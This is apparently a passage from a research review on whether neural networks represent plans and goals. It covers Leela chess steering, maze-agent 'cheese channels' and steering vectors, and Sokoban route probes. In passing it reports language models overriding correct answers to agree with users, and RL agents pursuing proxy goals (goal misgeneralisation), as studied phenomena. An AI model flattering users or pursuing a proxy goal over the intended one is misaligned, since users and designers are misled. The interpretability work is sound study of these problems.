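In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network plays. This comparison requires running the network again on each of the two resulting boards. In the example, the value head gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing on the original board, a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture, and a 0.3% chance of winning after the queen moves to c8. The 97.0% therefore shows that evaluating the next board would reveal the right move, but not that the value head had detected the win during the pass that chose the wrong one.

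Leela's tree search does look at the next board. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, *P* is the policy head's probability for the move, *n* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a factor that grows slowly. A low *P* delays the first visit to the queen capture. Once the search tries the move, the value head rates it a near-certain win, *Q* rises, and the search visits the move more often.

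Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the failures occur because the search that the policy head learned to imitate preferred quiet moves in these positions. If it did, the final layer would be doing what it was trained to do. They ran this search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was, by the error measure used in training.

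Training would thus have pushed the network toward the winning move if these positions had come up, but Sandmann and colleagues think they most likely never did. Training only rewards a layer for its effect across the games the network sees, and in those games the final layer does far more good than harm. The tournament rating rises by about 600 points between layer 13 and the full network. In actual play, Leela's search can also recover the winning move given enough visits, though on forgotten puzzles it needs more visits than it would with the move probabilities from layer 13.

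### A late shift towards safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the final layers favour safe moves, and that this preference outweighs the line that the look-ahead has found. They measured the preference with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of a conventional chess program. Each term *c* scores one aspect of a position, such as the safety of the player's own king. For each layer they computed

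preference for *c* = sum over legal moves *m* of *p*(*m*) × [*c*(board after *m*) − *c*(board now)]

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. The result is the average change in *c* if one picked moves according to that layer. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the end the four measures are about equal, so the final output balances attack and defence and is hardly timid.

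For the causal test, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the final preference for a given term, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then steered the network along it:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *r* · *u*

Here *h* is the activation vector, *u* is that direction scaled to length 1, *r* is the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and *α* is the strength. The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13, with *α* = −0.5, which shifts the activation by half the average length.

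On a general collection of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, this kind of steering raised the share the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with the strength chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other. With the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it. Steering equally strongly in random directions did much worse.

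### What the steering proves about the cause

Steering layer 13 is enough to bring back most of the lost solutions, and the direction of the steering matters. This is weaker evidence that a preference for safety removed them, because most of the solutions are sacrifices, checks or captures. Steering towards attacking play makes such moves more likely whether or not the network had already found the line.

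In the general collection, the paper's best setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The unsteered network fails about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles and steering solves 519 of these, which implies that about 450 were forgotten and about 690 were never solved. The gain therefore consists of roughly 280 forgotten puzzles and 240 that no layer had solved. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles is what we would expect from an override. The other 240 suggest that steering also makes the network more aggressive in general, although look-ahead may have supported some of those solutions without making them the network's top choice at any layer.

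Two other facts limit the conclusion. Pushes based on Stockfish terms with no direct link to safety also beat the random directions, though the effects were smaller and less consistent. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how the network implements the preference. A more direct test would leave layer 13 unchanged, find the part of the final MLP block's output that lowers the winning move's score, and check whether the same part responds to danger in ordinary positions.

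They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, so the phenomenon is not limited to one network. However, all the look-ahead and steering experiments were run on a single network.

### Evidence from a larger Leela network

*Beyond Search-Imitation*, published in August 2026, does not fill this gap. It works with the larger BT4 network and cites the override as a reason for training it further, but it only conjectures that training on game results restores overridden moves. It measures only the final output, not the intermediate layers, so it cannot distinguish a solution that the network found and dropped from one that it never preferred.

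BT4's wrong moves are consistent with an override. In 71% of the positions where it chose a wrong move, the solution ranked second, so the network had demoted it without discarding it. Further training recovered 29% of these second-ranked solutions and none that ranked sixth or lower. But a network that misjudged two close candidates would produce the same pattern. In the positions where training recovered the solution, BT4's value head had given the player a median advantage of only 0.02, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. Similarly, in the example from the smaller network, the value head did not indicate a win on the original board.

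The paper's control experiment is also relevant to the idea that caution is useful on average. When the researchers trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. They attribute the fall to training on positions unlike those in the network's own games. The experiment does not isolate the effect of caution, but it shows that a network can find more winning combinations and still be a much weaker player.

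The closest independent case comes from Lin and colleagues, who studied a position where BT4 ranked a mate in one second and traced the error to an overvaluation of defence. Removing the feature that marks the pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, about the same effect as removing the pawn itself. The later steps in their explanation are much weaker. For example, suppressing a feature for queen exchanges, which the g2 feature helps to activate, raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. The g2 feature is also in the first layer, and the pawn capture that BT4 preferred gives check, so the error is not clearly a late shift towards quiet play.

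### When a decoded line is not an intention

In a forgotten puzzle, the line that researchers decode is correct and affects the output, since cutting the link from the third move makes the first move less likely. But the network plays a different move. Anyone who used the line decoded at layer 12 to predict the network's play would be wrong, and the probe would still output a third move that is never played. A decoded line counts as a short-horizon intention only if it also outweighs everything else that influences the output.

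How often the network plays the winning line it has found depends on the positions. The filtered collection has 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, so the network fails to play about a quarter of the solutions that it ranked first at some layer. In the general collection, the share is closer to one in twenty. Both figures include puzzles in which a layer preferred the right move for a shallow reason, and neither covers quiet positions.

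In chess, the final output shows immediately whether the network plays the line it has found. This is harder to check in a system whose plan takes many steps, because a later computation may overturn the plan after someone has decoded it. A network that plays a wrong move may still have found the right one. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar cases in language models, where the middle layers contain a correct answer but the last layers replace it because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user.

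## Does a maze-solving network represent where it is going?

The plans researchers found in the chess network consist of later moves. An agent in a maze may need dozens of steps to reach its destination, so it could also represent the destination itself. Researchers have looked for such a representation in a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese. The mouse's behaviour outside training had already suggested that the cheese was not its only goal.

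### Cheese in the corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a program for succeeding at a task and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded actions more likely. One agent steered a mouse through randomly generated mazes and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

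This is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, the reward the designers chose, from the *behavioural objective*, the reward the agent appears to pursue. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earned the same reward in every training maze, so training did not favour learning one over the other.

Their formal test for goal misgeneralisation estimates the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some reward rather than from a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for the path of a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test also uses only behaviour, so it cannot show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the goal.

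Varying the goal's position during training helps. In CoinRun, a game where the coin normally lies at the far right of the level, placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agents found cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed the reward.

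### Cheese or corner?

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was placed at random within the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a grid up to 25 squares wide. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 layers. It takes a picture of the whole maze as input and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right or staying put. It has no memory, so it must compute each move, and any representation of a destination, from the current picture alone.

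The mazes have no loops, so there is one shortest path to the cheese and one to the corner. The square where the two paths split is called the *decision square*. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and in some of the others it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

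To predict which it would do, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The measurements were

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner,
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese,
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The formula predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted on, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

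Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one. Predictability alone doesn't show this, because a mouse that only wanted cheese, but gave up when the cheese was far away, would also be predictable from the two distances to the decision square. The role of the distance from the cheese to the corner is harder to explain unless the corner also attracts the mouse. This distance is the most useful of the three. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point, partly because those two are closely correlated and can stand in for each other.

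The researchers also argue that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close, even if the path to it is long. For an efficient maze solver, only the number of steps would matter. This claim is weaker, and in the paper's appendix the researchers are more cautious about straight-line distance than about steps. When they repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth.

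### Channels that follow the cheese

The maze agent is a *convolutional network*. Each layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of activations, called a *channel*, that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Each channel is therefore a rough map of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations.

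Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and found that the positive activations in 11 of these 128 channels moved with it. Channel 55 was the clearest example, with a patch of positive values wherever the cheese was. This is unremarkable by itself, because the input image shows where the cheese is.

To test whether the network uses these channels to decide where to go, the researchers replaced the activations of the 11 channels with values from another maze while the agent stood at the decision square. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should often change the agent's choice when it is not. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

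The difference shows that the channels affect the choice largely through the location of the cheese, but the 11% shows that they also carry something else that affects it. A second version of the test makes this clearer. In it, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and added a control, 11 other channels picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
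|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly selected channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to where the cheese was, as the hypothesis predicts. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing them disturbed the agent more than replacing random channels did. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest the channels they picked may have a large influence in general, and point out that an average over all squares can hide big changes at a few forks.

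### Moving the target with one activation

If the network uses a patch of positive values in channel 55 as the location of the cheese, creating such a patch elsewhere should send the agent there. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand, and letting the network finish its computation. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers had changed only one of 32,768 activations, and the agent still navigated the corridors competently.

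To measure the effect over whole mazes they used the *normalised path probability*. For a target square *t* steps from the start, it is

P_path = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the network gives to the correct first step, *p*₂ to the correct second step, and so on. The product inside the brackets is the probability of walking straight to the target. It shrinks with every extra step, and taking the *t*-th root corrects for this, so an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 at any distance.

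On 13 × 13 mazes from which the researchers had removed the cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates. A ten-step path scores about 0.62 if the agent takes nine of the steps with a probability of 98% each but makes the crucial turn only 1% of the time, although it will almost never arrive. The score is useful for comparing interventions, but it is a poor measure of how often an edit succeeds.

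Editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was stronger, which suggests that the network spreads the information over several channels. The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. An edit can attract the agent to a chosen place, but it competes with the agent's existing tendency to go to the top-right corner.

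Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels. This is likely, but a crude imitation of the usual activations would also be less effective than real cheese, so we can't infer from the gap how much of the mechanism is still missing.

### Vectors that push one way

The second kind of edit uses steering. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The result is the *cheese vector*:

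cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the mouse necessarily acts there as if there were no cheese. Although the vector was not recomputed as the mouse moved, subtracting it still substantially lowered the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, over 100 mazes.

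Adding the vector had no effect on that probability. If the vector measured how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction, which could have increased because the agent often passes the cheese by. The result makes more sense if the vector signals to the rest of the network that there is cheese at a particular place. Removing that signal takes away the information about the cheese, while doubling it adds no new information.

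Two other observations fit this explanation. In most but not all of the mazes Mini and colleagues examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The vector from one maze also worked in another, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. A vector that represented a general desire for cheese would not depend on the cheese's location.

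To compute the *top-right vector*, the researchers altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from those on the altered one. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, including in mazes where it would normally stop short. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network has a "priority" for going to the top right and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but it didn't. A simpler possibility is that the vector signals an open path into the extreme corner. Ordinary mazes contain no such path, so subtracting the vector would remove nothing, and the agent's usual tendency to go towards the corner would come from somewhere else. The vector would not help researchers stop the agent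 from going to the corner, which is the actual misgeneralisation.

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. Turner, who supervised the study, calls the two "motivational vectors" in a post about the work and describes the control they give as limited but substantial.

### Target, route and valuation

In the example of the woman driving to the pharmacy, the 11 channels correspond to a pin on her map. The pin marks the pharmacy but doesn't show her route over the bridge or why she needs the medicine.

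The experiments give no evidence that the channels hold a route. None of the edits changed a represented sequence of steps, and Mini and colleagues did not decode one. The later layers still have to turn a location into a first step, which means working out which branch of the maze leads there. They could do this without representing the whole path, for example by spreading a signal from the cheese along the open corridors until it reaches the mouse. The agent would then turn the right way at every fork, even though no part of the network represented the upcoming turns. The chess result differs mainly in that a probe decoded a specific later move. Researchers have found something closer to a route in agents that push boxes.

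A network could also represent the layout of the maze without representing a destination. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) studies transformers that solve mazes using *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features, much as Lin and colleagues did for chess. It reports features that correspond to individual connections between squares. A network needs some such information to navigate the maze, but the connections are the same for every possible target, so these features don't identify the destination.

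The channels also don't show how much the agent values the cheese. With the same kind of cheese signal, the agent pursues the cheese in one maze and ignores it in another, depending on the distances, so something later in the network must weigh the signal against the agent's tendency to go to the corner. Editing channel 55 also doesn't clearly change what the agent wants. If someone altered the pharmacy's address on the woman's phone, she would drive to the wrong place with the same goal as before. A network this simple may have no separate place for beliefs and desires, and a signal that draws the agent to wherever it points may be all the "wanting" there is. That would be a reason to call the signal a "goal", but the word would then mean much less than it does in discussions of what a system ultimately pursues.

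The training method gives each agent a second output, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come, but these estimates can mislead us about what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of their CoinRun agent. It gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The values were highest just before the wall where the coin had normally been, which suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials.

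Mini and colleagues argue instead that the network has several goals, which different situations activate, and that it represents them in a redundant, distributed and retargetable way. This fits *shard theory*, the proposal that training produces many such situational drives. Their evidence partly supports this view, since the network has more than one attractor and at least one of them has an internal signal that researchers can move. The "goal" behind the corner-seeking is much less well understood, because they found no channels that mark the corner and could not weaken the tendency by subtraction.

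### When training gives no reason to mark the target

Whether a network represents its target seems to depend on its training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tried to make a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent can collect every reward without detecting it.

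Mini and colleagues studied a maze network trained with the cheese on any open square in the top-right 5 × 5 region, so the agent had to locate the cheese for the last few steps. Networks trained with the cheese in a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that cheese channels develop only where training makes the cheese's exact position useful.

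Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also examined a maze network from Langosco and colleagues. They found channels that respond to walls, corridors and, in the second block of layers, the mouse, but none that respond specifically to the cheese. They suggest that training may have made the cheese unnecessary, or that the network may pick it out only in deeper layers. Although the 11 channels lie at a similar depth, the two findings may not conflict. Trim and Grayston judged the channels by eye on a handful of mazes. They may also have studied a different network, since Langosco and colleagues trained 15 that differ in how far their training made the cheese necessary.

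Their behavioural tests confirm that the network is drawn to the corner. In a maze without cheese, where the mouse could go up or take a path to the left that brought it closer to the corner, the network chose left with a probability of 96%. They also tested whether the agent visits the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. When they started the mouse in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, the network gave moving left towards it a probability of less than 10%. This is evidence against the idea, but from only one maze.

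*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze as "Cheese in the corner" to study training methods that might prevent goal misgeneralization. If such training produced a network that learned the intended goal, repeating the channel experiments on it would show whether the cheese signal changes or only the weight that later layers give to it.

### An agent with several targets

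*Heist* is a maze game in which the agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and open the matching locks to reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an online summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the work of Mini and colleagues to an agent trained on this game, using a network with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it had learned the key order as a habit and still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

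The thesis found no counterpart to the cheese channels. When the agent walked the same path several times with a different object at the end, the same channels responded each time. Their activations rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, but at a different level for each object. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could therefore change the agent's target. With an offset of +4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. It still navigated competently.

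The proposed explanation is *spatial gating*, in which strongly negative activations cover the regions the agent still has to visit and return towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive offset therefore makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the agent's next target is a different key.

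In a more direct test, the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went into the fourth arm every time. When they shuffled the objects between the arms, it still avoided the zeroed arms. The signal represents places rather than objects, and it covers everywhere the agent has left to go. That is more than a single target but not an ordered list of steps.

Probes gave similar results. They identified the agent's current target with up to 99.3% accuracy, in the third convolutional layer. Accuracy for the direction of the next move peaked at 67.3% in a later layer, compared with about 25% for guessing, so the target was much easier to decode than even one step of the route. The direction result is somewhat suspect, because that probe's accuracy fell to chance in the final layer even though the chosen move depends on what that layer contains.

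The results come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training. The thesis also reports that most edits to single positions needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and that the offsets may not work through the pathway the agent normally uses to choose a target. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence because zero is within the normal range. If the finding holds up elsewhere, it makes finding a labelled target in every network less likely, since the cheese channels may have been easy to find only because that agent had one object to look for.

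### Preferences across many maze agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what maze agents prefer without looking inside them. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned one target and then a second. Each agent then met every possible pair of 24 objects, many of them new to it, in 100 mazes per pair. Brown and Young tested whether a single score per object could explain the choices:

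probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' preferences were thus mostly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects.

This finding is compatible with goals that depend on the situation. Brown and Young averaged over 100 random mazes for each pair of targets, which evens out differences in distance, while Mini and colleagues examined how distances change the choice in a given maze. An agent could have a fairly stable preference between two targets and still choose the less preferred one when it is much closer.

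The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents still valued features of the first target after learning the second, and when the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The proxy an agent learns evidently depends on details of the network and the task, and an observer who sees the agent only in training cannot tell which proxy it has learned.

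## Can the plan of a box-pushing agent be read and rewritten?

The cheese channels of the maze network mark a destination, but nobody has found the route to it in that network's activations. Researchers have found routes in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game on a small walled grid. The player has to push four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, and boxes cannot be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can therefore make a level unsolvable.

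Pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor. A player has no reason to push that box aside until they work out how to reach the far one, so a level like this tests planning better than one where the player can correct a bad move.

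### An agent without a model of the game

Some game-playing programs search using a model of the game, which predicts the position after each move. A *model-free* agent has no such model and learns from rewards which actions to take. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an agent could learn to plan anyway.

Their agent, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is a convolutional network like the maze agent, so each of its channels is a rough map of the board. Unlike the maze agent, it has a memory, because it carries activations over from one move to the next. The version that most later work uses has three layers and runs through them three times, called *ticks*, before each move. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount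 for every step.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the next best network. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers forced it to stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it more ticks on the same board, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

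These results suggest planning, but extra ticks might also help a network that repeatedly applies shortcuts until its answer stops changing. Telling the two apart requires looking at the activations.

### Two labels for every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of the same design and did this. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

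- it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions,
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences,
- the plans influence how it acts.

There is good evidence that later moves influence the present one in chess networks. The evaluation condition also requires the agent to be able to reject a plan because of where it leads.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and gave each square two labels. *Agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can assign them only after the game, because the labels depend on what the agent does later. Together, the labels for the whole board trace the agent's path and the routes of the boxes.

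The probes for these labels are linear and very small. Each reads the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square, which takes 160 weights. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be accurate and useless. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each possible answer separately with

F1 = 2 · *P* · *R* / (*P* + *R*)

For the answer "left", *P* is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and *R* is the share of true "left" squares that the probe finds. The overall score is the average of the five scores, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

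The baseline was the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. The probes on the agent's activations scored far higher for both labels in all three layers. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the probes' input helped the baseline considerably but made little difference to the activation probes, so the agent evidently stores information about a square at that square's own position in its grid.

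This baseline is easy to beat, since the contents of a single square show little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. Probes that predict moves far in advance provide stronger evidence. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another agent of this design on levels selected for difficulty. Their probes reached F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for the agent's directions, and the box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

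### How routes grow and change

Bush and colleagues decoded the box labels after every tick and drew them as arrows on the board. The arrows usually join into lines between boxes and targets. Some lines grow from a box towards a target, and others grow back from a target towards a box until the two meet. The network often extends several lines in the same tick. Bush and colleagues describe this as parallelised *bidirectional search*, or search from both ends at once. The method suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

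The lines also change. In one level, the arrows first lead the upper-left box down through a corridor to a target. This is the shortest route, but the box would block the corridor, so the agent could not get behind it to push. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, although one of them can reach no other target. By the fifth tick, they lead the other box to a different target.

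Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. But they built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the agent corrects itself. They also altered the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three examples and kept the old route in two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

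### Writing a route into the agent

To test whether the decoded plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. In one set, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that held all the boxes and targets. In the other, it had to push a box to a target. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. Left alone, the agent takes the short way. The researchers tried to make it take the long one by changing its activations at a few squares:

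*g*′ = *g* + *w*

Here *g* is the activation vector at a square and *w* is the probe's weight vector for a particular label. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short way, and the vector for the appropriate direction where the long way begins. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long way. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

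| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between probes, so some of these levels are easy to disturb. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing because the random vectors hardly ever worked there.

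The researchers wrote only the start of the long route and a set of squares to avoid into the network. In their examples, the probes then decoded a new plan that followed the long route, so the network had filled in the rest. The edit changed the agent's route to the same destination, whereas Mini and colleagues moved a destination in the maze and the agent found its own way there.

Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every step, so their experiment doesn't show that the agent would have kept to the new route once the edits stopped. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on their own agent, it mostly formed a better plan and followed that.

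They also ran a harder test, on 24,000 situations from difficult levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) · *p* / (*p*·*p*)

Here *h* is the activation vector and *p* is the probe's weight vector. The researchers report that this more exact edit was necessary to see an effect on hard levels. Editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Some of the requested pushes would have ruined the level, and the agent tended not to make them, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions. When they counted a success if any of the three worked without an obvious dead end, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases by the first measure and 20.7% by the second.

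Bush and colleagues had found the reverse, with the agent's path easier to rewrite than the box's route. The choice of levels probably explains much of the difference. In their walking levels, the agent had no box to push on the way. In ordinary play it often pushes one, and the box's route then determines where the agent has to walk.

### Time to think

If the network builds routes a few squares at a time, extra ticks should help most where the routes are long. Bush and colleagues tested this on 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. The levels were like the one described at the start, in which the obvious first push seals off another box. With no extra steps, the agent solved at least half of the levels with a 2-square corridor. It needed two extra steps to solve half of those with 10 squares, and three for 14 squares. In their illustrations, a line of arrows grows back from the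 far end of the corridor, and the agent's first push changes once the line reaches the entrance.

The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied solved 4.7% more levels when given six extra steps. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though each step costs 0.1 of reward. They suspected that it does so to gain ticks before a push that it cannot undo. Several findings support this explanation:

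- Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and making the agent stand still for six steps removed about 75% of these early ones.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent afterwards followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments elsewhere. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 points otherwise.

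Taufeeque and colleagues also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As this penalty shrank, the agents stood still more and circled less, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. Training had thus taught the agent to delay when its plan was poor, even though the reward has no term for planning. The researchers acknowledge that a small share of the circles may be accidental.

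### How the network stores and extends a route

A probe shows that the activations contain a route, but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this computation through the network's weights. They found that the plan can be read without a probe, because individual channels hold it. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

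Of the 96 channels the researchers examined, 20 represent the movement of boxes, 10 represent the movement of the agent and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the *path channels*. Some are short-term and hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others are long-term and hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel then stores the later push until the earlier one is over, when the later push moves to the short-term channel.

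To check that the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values these channels had stored from earlier ticks, while still letting the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Rewriting the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Rewriting the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers suggest that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

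The network builds a route in the following way.

1. *Starting.* Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent put small amounts of activation into the path channels next to them.
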